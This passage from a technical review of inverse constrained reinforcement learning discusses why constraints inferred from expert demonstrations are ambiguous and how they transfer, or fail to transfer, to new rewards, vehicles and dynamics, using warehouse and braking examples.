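Most ICRL methods also let the agent try out behaviour while they are still learning what is forbidden. This is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real robot. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this risk by using only safe demonstrations. The method first trains a model of the dynamics on the expert's movements. It then uses the model, rather than a robot, to generate paths near the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. Optimisation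 theory implies that if a small change to the expert's path would have earned more reward, a constraint must be blocking that change, so the method trains the constraint network to treat these improved paths as forbidden.

In simulated robot tasks, this method recovered constraints more accurately and produced safer agents than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets, and it used less data. Those earlier methods also needed recordings of behaviour that might break the constraint. But the improved paths are no more reliable than the dynamics model, which is trained only on expert behaviour. The method also depends heavily on the expert's path being nearly optimal among similar paths. If the expert overlooked a better path nearby, the method would label that path forbidden.

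## What demonstrations cannot determine about a constraint

Zhang and colleagues note that ICRL methods have few theoretical guarantees of recovering the true constraint. More demonstrations reduce the errors that come from small samples, but two different constraints can lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that more than one cost function fits the data equally well, however much data there is.

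### Costs that permit the same policies

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying both the cost c and the limit b by a positive constant k leaves the set of allowed policies unchanged and only divides λ by k. A learned cost of 3 per collision therefore measures how bad collisions are only relative to the limit or to other costs in the same model.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also makes no difference. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the cost of moving from s to the next state s′:

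new cost = c(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The terms added along a trajectory cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first, and later steps cancel in the same way. The policy does not affect the starting state, so the expected total cost of every policy changes by the same amount. Changing the limit b by that amount keeps the same policies within it.

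For example, let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the warehouse's busy aisle and 0 everywhere else. Entering the aisle now costs an extra 9, each further step inside costs 1 less, and leaving costs 10 less. Someone who read this cost function might conclude that entering the aisle is dangerous and leaving it does some good. But for a robot that starts elsewhere, the extra costs always add up to zero. (To avoid negative costs, the designers could add 10 to every step and 100 to the limit, which also changes nothing.)

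Potential shaping has the same effect on rewards, which limits *identifiability* results in IRL. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), expert behaviour alone determines the reward only up to a potential of this kind. The ambiguity doesn't matter in the environment that produced the demonstrations, but it can matter elsewhere, because the cancellation depends on γ and, when the cost is averaged over possible next states, on the dynamics.

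### What an active limit hides

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study how a constraint affects what IRL can learn. They assume that the constraint is known and the reward unknown, the reverse of the usual assumption in ICRL. Their expert maximises reward minus a convex penalty on its policy. The most common penalty is negative entropy, which acts as a bonus for randomness. With this bonus and no constraint, the expert takes every action with nonzero probability, and the ratios between these probabilities determine the reward up to potential shaping.

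A constraint is active when the expert's cost is exactly at the limit. Theorem 4.5 in their paper shows that an active constraint enlarges the set of rewards that fit. If Slater's condition holds, the expert is optimal for exactly those rewards that are the sum of four parts:

- a base reward calculated from the penalty and the expert's behaviour, which for the entropy bonus is proportional to the logarithm of each action's probability
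- any potential shaping
- any non-negative multiple of the cost function of each active constraint
- any reduction in the reward of state-action pairs the expert never uses

The entropy bonus removes the last part, because the expert then uses every action in every state it visits, but the part that comes from active constraints remains.

Their example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2, and the expert may choose the second action at most 75% of the time. If g is the gap between the two rewards, an expert with the entropy bonus and no cap would choose the second action with probability eᵍ/(1 + eᵍ). For g = 2 this is 0.88, which is above the cap, so the capped expert chooses it 75% of the time. An uncapped expert would do the same if the gap were ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and a capped expert does so for any larger gap. An observer who knows about the cap can therefore infer only that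 the gap is at least 1.10. An observer who doesn't know about it would infer a gap of exactly 1.10, a little over half the true value.

ICRL poses the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the rewards, here 0 and 2, but not the constraint. Suppose the second action costs c and the first costs nothing. The capped expert behaves like an uncapped one whose reward for the second action is 2 − λc, so 2 − λc = ln 3 and λc ≈ 0.90. The behaviour determines only this product, so it is consistent with a cost of 1, λ = 0.90 and a limit of 0.75, but also with a cost of 9, λ = 0.10 and a limit of 6.75.

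These two solutions differ only in scale, but in a third there is no limit, and the expert might just dislike the second action enough to subtract 0.90 from its reward. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses methods that learn −λc as a single term, called a reward correction, without separating λ from c. In this example, a reward correction of −0.90 reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it would stop doing so if the reward for the second action rose to 4. An expert with a limit would still choose that action 75% of the time, whereas one with a fixed dislike of 0.90 would choose it about 96% of the time.

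The same reasoning works with many states. An expert with the entropy bonus behaves as if it were maximising r − λc with no limit on cost, so unlimited demonstrations determine that combined reward up to potential shaping. If r is known, they also determine λc up to potential shaping. With several constraints, they determine only the sum of the λc terms, so a penalty of 0.90 might come entirely from a limit on collisions, entirely from a limit on noise, or partly from each.

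If the limit isn't active, λ is zero and so is λc, whatever the cost function is. For example, an expert who wants to choose the second action only 88% of the time would produce the same demonstrations with a cap of 95%, a cap of 90%, or no cap. The same is true of the optimality conditions that Zhang and colleagues use to infer constraints, where an inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero and drops out of the equations.

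### Which costs fit the expert's choices

An expert with the entropy bonus reveals more about its preferences than one that always takes the best permitted action. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) describe what can be inferred from the latter as a set of cost functions, the feasible cost set.

They start from the reward advantage of an action, which is the extra long-run reward the expert would get by taking that action once and then going back to its usual policy. The cost advantage is the extra long-run cost, defined in the same way. In the warehouse, where the driver makes one choice per trip, each advantage is just the difference from route C. Suppose there is also a route D through the staff canteen. It is slow, with a reward of 3, and because the robot sometimes runs into people there, it does 20 units of harm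 per trip on average. The driver always takes C. Their conditions for a cost function to be in the set are:

| Route | Reward | Reward advantage | Driver takes it | Required cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, busy aisle | 10 | 5 | No | Above zero |
| B, rough ramp | 9 | 4 | No | Above zero |
| C, long way round | 5 | 0 | Yes | Zero |
| D, canteen | 3 | −2 | No | Zero or below |

The conditions assume either a hard constraint or a soft one with an expert who never randomises. The condition for C then holds automatically, because an action the expert always takes can't have a higher or lower cost than the expert's own policy. The conditions for A and B follow from the driver's choices. If A's reward were 5 higher than C's and its cost were no higher, an optimal driver would choose A.

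The condition for D doesn't follow from the driver's behavior, because D gives less reward than C and the driver would avoid it whether it was harmless or deadly. Yue and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that, under a hard constraint, the expert remains optimal whatever cost such an action has. They rule out positive costs by defining the feasible cost set to include only cost functions that give a positive cost advantage to as few state-action pairs as possible. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe the same preference for the smallest set of constraints in ICRL more generally. The 2025 paper on reward corrections omits this minimality requirement from its definition of the feasible cost set but repeats the condition for actions like D, which doesn't follow without it.

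The conditions are also insufficient for soft constraints. The proof assumes that the expert can be optimal whatever D costs, but mixing a low-cost action with a high-cost one can raise the expected reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1, C costs 1, A and B cost 2, and D costs 0. These costs satisfy every condition in the table. But taking A on half the trips and D on the other half gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 at an expected cost of 1. Always taking C gives only 5, so a driver who does that isn't optimal.

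The Lagrange multiplier gives a condition that works. The expert must be optimal for r − λc, so a single λ has to satisfy this inequality for every action:

λ × cost advantage ≥ reward advantage

If λ is positive, the expert's total cost must also equal the limit. With the costs above, A requires λ to be at least 5 and D requires it to be at most 2, so no λ satisfies both. For D, the inequality puts only a lower bound on the cost. The driver's choices show that D's cost can't be much lower than C's, but it could still be a thousand times as high. The minimality requirement rules out the high costs that the data allow.

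Even where the driver's choices do reveal a cost, they reveal little about its size. Yue and colleagues write every cost function in their set as:

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) × reward advantage + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the expected future cost under the expert's policy, so the last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −V. Under a hard constraint, V is zero and only the first term remains. The multiplier ζ can be any positive number for a route like A or B, so a route that scratches a parcel and a route that kills someone can have the same inferred cost. The cost advantage also covers everything that follows the action, so it may come from the action itself or from a later state. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) examines this distinction in detail.

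Ties between actions are another source of ambiguity. An expert with two equally good paths may always take the same one for no particular reason, so the unused path doesn't necessarily break the constraint. Yue and colleagues say informally that it must if its reward equals that of the expert's path, but their formal conditions correctly don't require this.

### Harms the expert was never tempted to cause

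Route D is the most harmful route in the warehouse, but the driver's demonstrations contain no evidence of this because the driver gives up nothing by avoiding it.

Yue and colleagues tested six ways of exploring four small grid worlds in which an agent had to reach a target without entering forbidden cells. The agents' rewards and costs approached the expert's, but in two of the grids the similarity between the inferred and true constraints levelled off below a perfect match. The methods identified the forbidden cells that offered a better route to the target but missed others that didn't affect the expert's best path. More exploration couldn't have fixed this, because the missed cells weren't needed to explain the expert's behaviour.

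The gap becomes dangerous when the reward changes. Suppose the company moves its loading bay next to the canteen, and the reward for route D rises from 3 to 6. A robot with no constraint would still take A, earning a reward of 10 and doing 1 unit of harm. A robot that had learned from the driver would treat A and B as forbidden, so it would choose D, with a reward of 6, over C, with a reward of 5, and do 20 units of harm. The inferred constraint is right about A and B, but ruling them out leaves D as the most rewarding route.

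A more capable agent can create the same problem without any change in the task. A robot that weaves between people might get through the canteen faster than the driver could, which would give the robot, unlike the driver, an incentive to choose D. The robot might also have options that the driver lacked. If the remote control had no button for switching off the collision sensor, the driver's demonstrations contain no evidence about whether switching it off is acceptable.

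Experts who make mistakes reveal more, at least in theory. In the maximum-entropy model used by most ICRL methods, the expert takes every permitted path with some probability. If only C and D are allowed, the driver should take D on about 12% of trips, so hundreds of trips without D would be strong evidence that it is forbidden. But this evidence weakens as the harmful path's reward falls relative to C's. If D's reward were 10 lower than C's instead of 2 lower, the model would predict one trip through the canteen in about 22,000. At 20 lower, it would predict one in about 485 million. Real people are also unlikely to choose very bad routes at exactly the rate the model assumes. An inactive soft constraint doesn't leave even this weak evidence, because its cost has no effect on the probability of any path.

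### Treating unvisited places as forbidden

Methods can also make the opposite error and treat everything the expert avoided as forbidden. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who have different preferences but share hard constraints. In a 6 × 6 grid with grass, rocks and water, one expert preferred to walk on grass and the other on rocks, and neither could enter the water. The researchers generated ten demonstrations from each expert and mixed them without labels. Their method, MOCI, sorts the demonstrations into groups, learns each group's preferences, and forbids unvisited tiles with a greedy search like that of Scobee and Sastry.

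MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles because neither expert had gone there. In a separate test with 50 sets of demonstrations, it found about 96% of the forbidden tiles on average, but about 13% of the tiles it marked were permitted. As in Scobee and Sastry's grid, more demonstrations made these false alarms rarer. With 20 demonstrations, false alarms were slightly more common on a 10 × 10 grid than on a 5 × 5 grid, because the same number of paths covered a smaller share of the larger grid.

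Shah and colleagues call the stopping threshold, which trades missed obstacles against false alarms, arguably the most critical setting in the method. The demonstrations can't determine the right threshold, because an avoided tile looks the same whether the experts disliked it or could not enter it.

The minimality rule of Yue and colleagues assigns no cost to an unvisited place that offers no reward, while MOCI may forbid it. Both rely on an assumption where the data are missing. A false prohibition is usually safer than a missed one, because it tends to reduce reward rather than cause harm. But it can also be dangerous. If a warehouse has an emergency bay that no driver has ever needed, a robot that treats the bay as forbidden won't use it to escape a fire in the aisle.

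### Other reasons for avoiding an action

All these inferences depend on a model of the expert. To infer that route B is forbidden, ICRL assumes that the driver knows the routes, wants the stated reward and chooses well. If any of these assumptions is false, the driver may avoid B for a reason unrelated to harm.

A demonstrator may pass up reward because of something the assumed reward leaves out, such as a driver's wish to save battery, rather than because of a constraint. Small errors in the assumed reward can also add up over a long task. If the assumed reward is wrong by up to η at each step, the calculated reward advantage can be wrong by up to 2η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can create or hide an advantage of almost 2.

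Noise in the expert's choices can also look like a constraint. In the two-action example, the expert chose the second action 75% of the time because of a cap. A noisier expert without a cap, whose choice probabilities are proportional to exp(0.55r) instead of exp(r), would also choose it 75% of the time when the rewards are 0 and 2. An observer who knows the rewards but not the expert's noise level therefore can't tell which expert produced the demonstrations, even with an unlimited number of them.

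Habit and ignorance have similar effects. A driver who learned the job before the ramp was built may keep taking C out of habit, and a new driver may not know that the ramp exists. In both cases, an algorithm that assumes the driver compared all the routes will infer that something is wrong with B. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work on a related error in learning rewards, showing that an algorithm that is wrong about which options the person was choosing from can make catastrophic errors in the inferred reward.

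A demonstrator may also cause harm without knowing it. No sensor records the parcels that break on the ramp, so a driver might use B every day without ever learning about the damage. A method that never forbids demonstrated behaviour would then have to classify B as permitted, and more demonstrations from the same driver would only reinforce the mistake.

Trying to learn the expert's biases from the data along with the constraint runs into a problem already known for rewards. According to Skalse and Abate, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both a person's reward and how the person acts on it from a single dataset. The same problem arises with the driver, because "B is forbidden and the driver chooses well" and "B is permitted and the driver has a habit" predict the same trips.

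### How much error in the expert model is tolerable

For rewards, researchers have worked out precisely which errors in the expert model are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the three most common models with unlimited data. One assumes that the expert always acts optimally. The Boltzmann model assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The analysis uses two standards for the inferred reward: that it has the same optimal policies as the true one, or that it ranks all policies in the same order. These are the errors that each model tolerates:

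| Assumed expert | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | Can't guarantee the ranking even with a correct model |
| Boltzmann | Any behaviour that includes every action and favours the best ones | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model is much more robust to misspecification than the assumption of optimality. Even if a driver's mistakes don't follow the pattern it predicts, the inferred reward will still have the right optimal policies, as long as the best action in each state is the one the driver takes most often. This condition fails when a strong habit makes another action more common. None of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the algorithm uses the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics.

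Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics does not guarantee a small error in the reward. In 2022 they had expected a slightly wrong discount factor to lead to a slightly wrong reward. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

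Potential shaping explains why. Suppose an algorithm assumes γ = 0.99 when the true value is 0.98. It can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing how well the reward fits the demonstrations, even if Φ is 1,000 in some state. But the added terms cancel between successive steps only if the discount factor is 0.99. With the true value, an extra reward of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 remains each time the agent enters that state. This error grows in proportion to Φ, so it has no upper limit.

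Small errors in the observed behaviour can also greatly change the inferred reward. If an expert chooses one action 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, a tiny change in these percentages reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model of the expert, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. These worst cases rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a typical application goes badly wrong. Restricting the possible rewards in advance can remove some of these cases.

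These theorems concern rewards, and at least one of them, the tolerance of a wrong noise level, doesn't carry over to constraints. When the reward is unknown, a wrong noise level only changes the scale of the inferred reward, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. ICRL fixes the scale by treating the reward as known, so a wrong noise level can produce a constraint that doesn't exist, as in the two-action example. The result about discount factors probably has a counterpart for constraints, because λc is also determined only up to potential shaping. But a known reward and a ban on negative costs restrict the possible values of λc, and a proof would have to account for that.

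Some results apply directly to constraints. Zhang and colleagues analyse how errors in the dynamics affect an inferred constraint whose mathematical form is known except for some parameters. Yue and colleagues consider errors in the estimated dynamics and in the estimated expert policy. They prove that every cost function in the true feasible set has a similar one in the estimated set, and that the difference between them shrinks as the estimates improve. The bound gets worse when the expert is nearly indifferent between actions. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the smallest non-zero reward advantage is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the advantage can change the cost by as much as 1, the whole range.

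This bound still allows any cost function in the set, and it assumes that the expert is optimal. If a driver takes C out of habit, more demonstrations make the estimate of the driver's policy more accurate but don't remove the false constraint on B, because the habit is part of that policy.

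## What happens when an inferred constraint is used in a new environment

The main reason to infer a constraint, rather than just copy the expert, is to reuse it when the task, robot or surroundings change, such as with a new reward, a different vehicle or another building. But as Yue and colleagues noted in 2025, most ICRL papers test a constraint only in the environment where the algorithm learned it. Ambiguities in the constraint that are harmless there can become dangerous in a new environment.

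### The obstacle and the point of no return

Suppose a driver is heading towards a fallen tree at 20 m/s on a road too narrow to swerve on. The brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v with deceleration a is v²/(2a), which here is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. A careful driver therefore never gets closer than 40 metres to the tree at that speed.

Suppose a car must avoid hitting a tree. The failure set contains only the states in which the car has hit the tree. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid hitting it, such as approaching at 20 metres per second from 30 metres away with brakes that can't stop it in time. Changing the brakes can therefore change the tube but not the failure set, which depends only on where the tree is.

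In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers the tube rather than the failure set. Their Lemma 4.1 states that two experts with the same goal and dynamics have exactly the same optimal policies if one must never enter the failure set and the other must never enter the tube. The first expert must also avoid the tube, because entering it leads inevitably to the failure set. Since the tube contains the failure set, the second expert avoids both. Demonstrations therefore can't reveal which of the two constraints an expert is following.

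The tube contains the states where failure is "inevitable" in the sense that the worst possible disturbance, such as a patch of ice, would cause it whatever the driver did. A driver who enters the tube may still avoid failure if there is no ice or if the trip ends before the collision. The lemma therefore holds only if the expert guards against the worst case and the task lasts long enough for the failure to happen.

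Theorem 4.2 shows which of the two constraints an algorithm will find. The expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus while avoiding the failure set. The algorithm starts with no constraint and trains an agent on the same objective. It then trains a classifier to tell the agent's states from the expert's. If ρ(s) is how often each of them visits state s, the best possible classifier gives the cost:

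c(s) = log( ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

The agent sometimes visits the states inside the tube and the expert never does, so their cost is infinite. Both have some chance of visiting every other state, so the cost there is finite. After a single round of training, the states with infinite cost are therefore exactly those in the tube.

This argument assumes perfect optimisation, unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. It also assumes the expert has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube. The entropy bonus ensures this in theory, but in practice many safe states won't appear in the demonstrations, and the classifier will classify them as forbidden too. Demonstrations of several tasks under the same constraint cover more of the safe states.

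Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle while a disturbance pushed them around. The agile car could reverse at up to 0.9 units of distance per unit of time, slightly faster than the strongest push of about 0.85. The sluggish car could reverse at only 0.1. For each car, the researchers trained experts that were given the obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, and inferred a constraint. They also calculated the true tubes with a standard numerical solver.

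The sluggish car had the larger tube, and each learned constraint resembled the tube of the car that produced the demonstrations. The paper shows this match in plots averaged over three runs, without exact figures, and attributes the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts rarely visited. The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Most ICRL experiments use agile robots, which may explain why people had assumed that the method recovers the failure set.

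### Changing the brakes

The original driver's demonstrations produce a forbidden zone that begins v²/10 metres from the tree, or 40 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second. Other vehicles need different zones:

| Vehicle | Braking | Distance needed to stop | Learned zone of 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 8 m/s² | 25 m | 15 m too long |
| Original car | 5 m/s² | 40 m | Correct |
| Loaded lorry | 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 40 m too short |

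If the lorry starts braking at the edge of the learned zone, it hits the tree at √(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 40) ≈ 14 metres per second.

The learned zone can still keep the lorry safe if the lorry plans its whole path to stay out of it. Qadri and colleagues explain that such a path also stays out of the failure set, which is inside the zone. The lorry must therefore stay at least v²/10 metres from the tree at every moment until it stops. With its weak brakes, it can do that only by starting to brake 80 metres from the tree, which happens to be its true stopping distance. In general, though, this kind of planning makes a less agile system too cautious, because the system must also avoid states from which it would enter the learned zone but could still avoid the harm.

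So the lorry is safe if it plans ahead with an accurate model of its brakes, or learns by trial and error in a simulator that models them accurately, but not if a filter only checks whether its next state is forbidden.

The sports car, by contrast, has to slow down earlier than necessary, and sometimes no policy is permitted. When it is 30 metres from the tree and travelling at 20 metres per second, it is already inside the learned forbidden zone, although it could stop with 5 metres to spare.

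Agile demonstrators don't cause either problem. If the original car could stop instantly, the learned zone would be the tree itself, and you could work out any vehicle's stopping distance from that. Qadri and colleagues therefore suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every inferred constraint forbids. With the three vehicles in the table, this leaves the sports car's zone of 25 metres, which is closer to the truth but still larger than the tree. The method would also miss a real hazard if even one inferred constraint left it out. The paper doesn't test this idea or train agents with transferred constraints, so its conclusions about transfer rest on the mathematics.

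### Folding the constraint into the reward

A new environment can also have a different reward. Whether the agent still acts as cautiously as the expert may then depend on whether the algorithm learned the constraint separately or as part of a correction to the reward.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning a cost function c separately from its multiplier λ is an unnecessary complication. ICRL usually involves three nested problems: choosing c, choosing λ and training a policy. But if the algorithm may choose any non-negative multiple of each cost function it considers, λ is redundant, because λc is already one of the available cost functions. They prove that the problems with and without λ then have the same optimal value, so an ordinary IRL algorithm can learn λc directly.

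They tested this on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five runs per method. Even a basic version broke the true constraint less often than MECL, the benchmark's version of the maximum-entropy method. An improved version also collected more reward before any violation. Most of its extra reward came from a penalty that kept the learned cost close to zero on the demonstrated trajectories. On HalfCheetah, both the improved version and MECL kept violations close to zero even when 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint.

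The new method used the RL algorithm SAC, while the benchmark's MECL used PPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing λ. Hugessen and colleagues tried to rebuild MECL with SAC, but it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between runs. They conclude that the simpler approach can compete with ICRL, not that it is always better.

Yue and colleagues compared upper bounds on the number of samples that the two approaches need. The bound for explicit constraints is larger than the bound for reward corrections by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring other constants. This factor is 100 when γ = 0.9 and 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The extra samples are used to estimate each action's reward advantage, which determines where the constraint has to apply. Because these are upper bounds, the comparison shows that the guarantee for constraints is weaker, but not that every ICRL algorithm needs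 that many more samples.

They also found a drawback of reward corrections. In their example, an unsafe path has a reward of 2 and a safe path has a reward of 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1 − β on the unsafe path explains this for any β above zero. With β = 0.5, the correction is −1.5. In the new environment, the unsafe path is worth β more and the safe path β less:

| Path | Old reward | Old corrected reward | New reward | New corrected reward |
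|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correction makes the agent choose the safe path in the old environment and the unsafe path in the new one. A hard constraint would rule out the unsafe path in both environments, however large its reward.

A correction of −100 would also have explained the expert's choice, and it would have worked in both environments, so a reward correction can transfer. But the demonstrations only show that the penalty must be greater than 1, and the new environment requires a penalty greater than 2.

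Yue and colleagues also worked through a small grid in which the goal is worth 10, the discount factor γ is 0.7, and a correction of −3 keeps the agent out of a forbidden cell. At the decisive step, the unsafe move is worth 0.49 × 10 − 3 = 1.9 and the safe one about 2.4. The unsafe move becomes better if the goal's reward rises above about 12. When they doubled the reward to 20 and also made some moves random, the agent entered the forbidden cell.

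### Tests in new environments

The main experiments used four 7 × 7 grid worlds. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the original versions and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones, and the share of random moves rose from 5% to 10%. In the original grids, learning was faster with reward corrections than with inferred cost functions. In the new grids, reward corrections led to policies that entered forbidden cells, while policies trained with inferred cost functions reached zero cost and earned about as much reward as the expert.

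These tests were hard for a fixed penalty because the reward rose by a factor of up to 15. A separate test with a soft constraint raised the goal's reward in smaller steps. The correction remained safe at 1.4 times the original reward but not at 1.6 times, while the cost function remained safe at twice the original.

Another experiment used HalfCheetah. In the new environment, rewards were 10% higher and the robot's observations contained random noise. The reward correction again learned faster at first but failed to prevent violations in the new environment, where the cost function did better. The experiment made both changes at once and used three runs, so it doesn't show whether the higher rewards or the noise caused the failure.

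Hugessen and colleagues had already suggested avoiding this problem by using their learned term as a constraint in the new task, with a new λ. The term differs from an ICRL cost function only in scale, so they see no loss of transferability. In the two-path example, treating the learned penalty of 1.5 as a cost and setting the limit at zero would rule out the unsafe path whatever the rewards. The grid-world experiments kept the correction as a fixed penalty, so they don't test this suggestion.

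A soft constraint also needs a limit. In the earlier two-action example, the expert's average learned cost is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. With this limit, the agent would behave correctly after a rise in reward if the expert had a real cap, but not if the expert only disliked the second action. The disagreement is therefore more about how to use the learned term than how to learn it, and for soft constraints we can't resolve it from the demonstrations alone.

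### When an inferred cost still works

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove a guarantee only for actions that would bring more reward than the expert's policy in both the old environment and the new one. The inferred cost of such an action must be positive, so a hard limit of zero forbids it in the new environment too. The proof assumes that the cost estimate is accurate enough, and the guarantee covers nothing if no action meets the reward condition in both environments.

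In the warehouse, routes A and B meet the condition. Route D, through the canteen, doesn't, because it became tempting only after the loading bay moved. The lorry example has a similar problem. Driving on at full speed 60 metres from the tree is fatal in the lorry but was safe in the original car, so the original driver had no reason to avoid it.

The guarantee is weaker for soft constraints. In an example from Yue and colleagues, simplified here by leaving out the discount factor, the cost limit is 0.8 and a short path goes through a cell with a true cost of 1. An inferred cost of 0.85 is enough to explain why the expert avoids the path. In the new environment, the agent slips and misses the cell 10% of the time. The expected true cost is then 0.9, still over the limit, but the expected inferred cost is 0.765, so the agent takes the path and breaks the true limit. Yue and colleagues prove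 that this can't happen with actions covered by the hard-constraint condition if the dynamics stay the same and the old environment's optimal policies are still optimal in the new one.

A safe constraint can still be useless, since one that forbids everything the expert didn't do would pass the safety test. Theorem 5.7 in the same paper therefore gives conditions under which the policy that is best under the true constraint also does well under the inferred one. It assumes that both environments have the same true cost, that the agent receives an entropy bonus, and that every permitted state gets at least some minimum share of visits. The policy's shortfall is then small if the inferred cost already works well with the new reward under the old dynamics, and either the two sets of dynamics are similar or the error in the inferred cost is small.

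The theorem gives little idea of how similar the old and new environments must be. One of its constants shrinks exponentially as 1/(1 − γ) grows. With γ = 0.9, an entropy bonus of weight 1 and rewards (after subtracting the weighted cost) of up to 1, the bound multiplies the error under the old dynamics by more than a billion. The theorem also concerns finding a good policy, and doesn't bound the harm that an agent trained on the inferred cost would do.

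### When inferred rewards carry over

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a sharper result for the reverse problem, where the constraint is known and the algorithm infers the reward. With an entropy bonus, every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the right policy under all slightly different dynamics and all cost limits only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant (Theorem 4.12). Determining it up to potential shaping isn't enough, because whether the shaping terms cancel depends on the dynamics. They show that, however small the permitted change, there are two sets of dynamics for which only the true reward, up to an added constant, gives the right policy in both.

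Demonstrations from one environment never determine the reward that precisely if there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of state and action. But designers can restrict the reward to a combination of a few chosen features. If no such combination could be mistaken for potential shaping or for a multiple of the cost, the demonstrations determine the true reward. Designers who know the dynamics can check this condition in advance.

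Their experiment used a 6 × 6 grid with two restricted areas and an expert whose behaviour the algorithm knew exactly. One version allowed rewards only in the 20 cells around the edge, which satisfies the condition, and the other allowed them in all 36 cells, which doesn't. The researchers also ran ordinary IRL, which ignores the constraints and has to explain the expert's caution through the reward. They then removed the cost limits and measured how far each agent fell short of the best score under the true reward:

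| Method | Cells that may have a reward | Shortfall with original limits | Shortfall without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL with the constraints | 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| IRL with the constraints | 36 | Almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| IRL ignoring the constraints | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| IRL ignoring the constraints | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The most flexible method that ignored the constraints did reasonably well until the limits changed, and then did worst of all. Including a constraint in the reward can therefore fail when either the limit or the reward changes.

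Theorem 4.12 doesn't directly apply to inferred costs, but a similar problem is likely because demonstrations also determine λc only up to potential shaping. Restricting the cost to a few features could help here too. For example, a cost that depends only on whether the car is touching something cannot represent a 40-metre stopping distance. But the designers would have to know in advance which features matter, and the cost would miss any harm those features don't describe.

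### Inference that allows for different dynamics

A policy trained with a correct cost function can still be unsafe in a new environment. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy that meets its cost limit in training can easily exceed it in a real environment with different dynamics. They therefore look for policies that meet the limit despite the mismatch. An inferred constraint adds a second source of error, because the algorithm uses its model of the dynamics to infer what the expert was avoiding.

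*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) shows that differences between the training environment and the real one can make inferred constraints unreliable enough to cause unsafe movements. Its algorithm, AR-ICRL, accounts for these differences when inferring the constraint. It represents errors in the dynamics as an opponent that interferes with the agent. The agent learns to behave safely despite the opponent, and the algorithm then adjusts the constraint until the agent's behaviour matches the expert's. In the braking example, the opponent might weaken the brakes at the worst moment, so the agent would have to learn to leave a larger margin.

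The experiments cover grid-like and continuous environments. According to Yue and colleagues, the method deals only with a predefined set of dynamics that don't vary much, and moving constraints to genuinely new environments remains largely unexplored. For example, training against an opponent that can reduce braking by a tenth would not prepare an agent for brakes half as strong. A more powerful opponent would make the agent safer in bad conditions but slower in ordinary ones.

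The event-order constraints that *ILCL* learns may be less sensitive to dynamics, since a robot has to fetch the key before opening the door however well it brakes. Some of the new environments in that paper have tilts of 45° or 90°, which require different movements.

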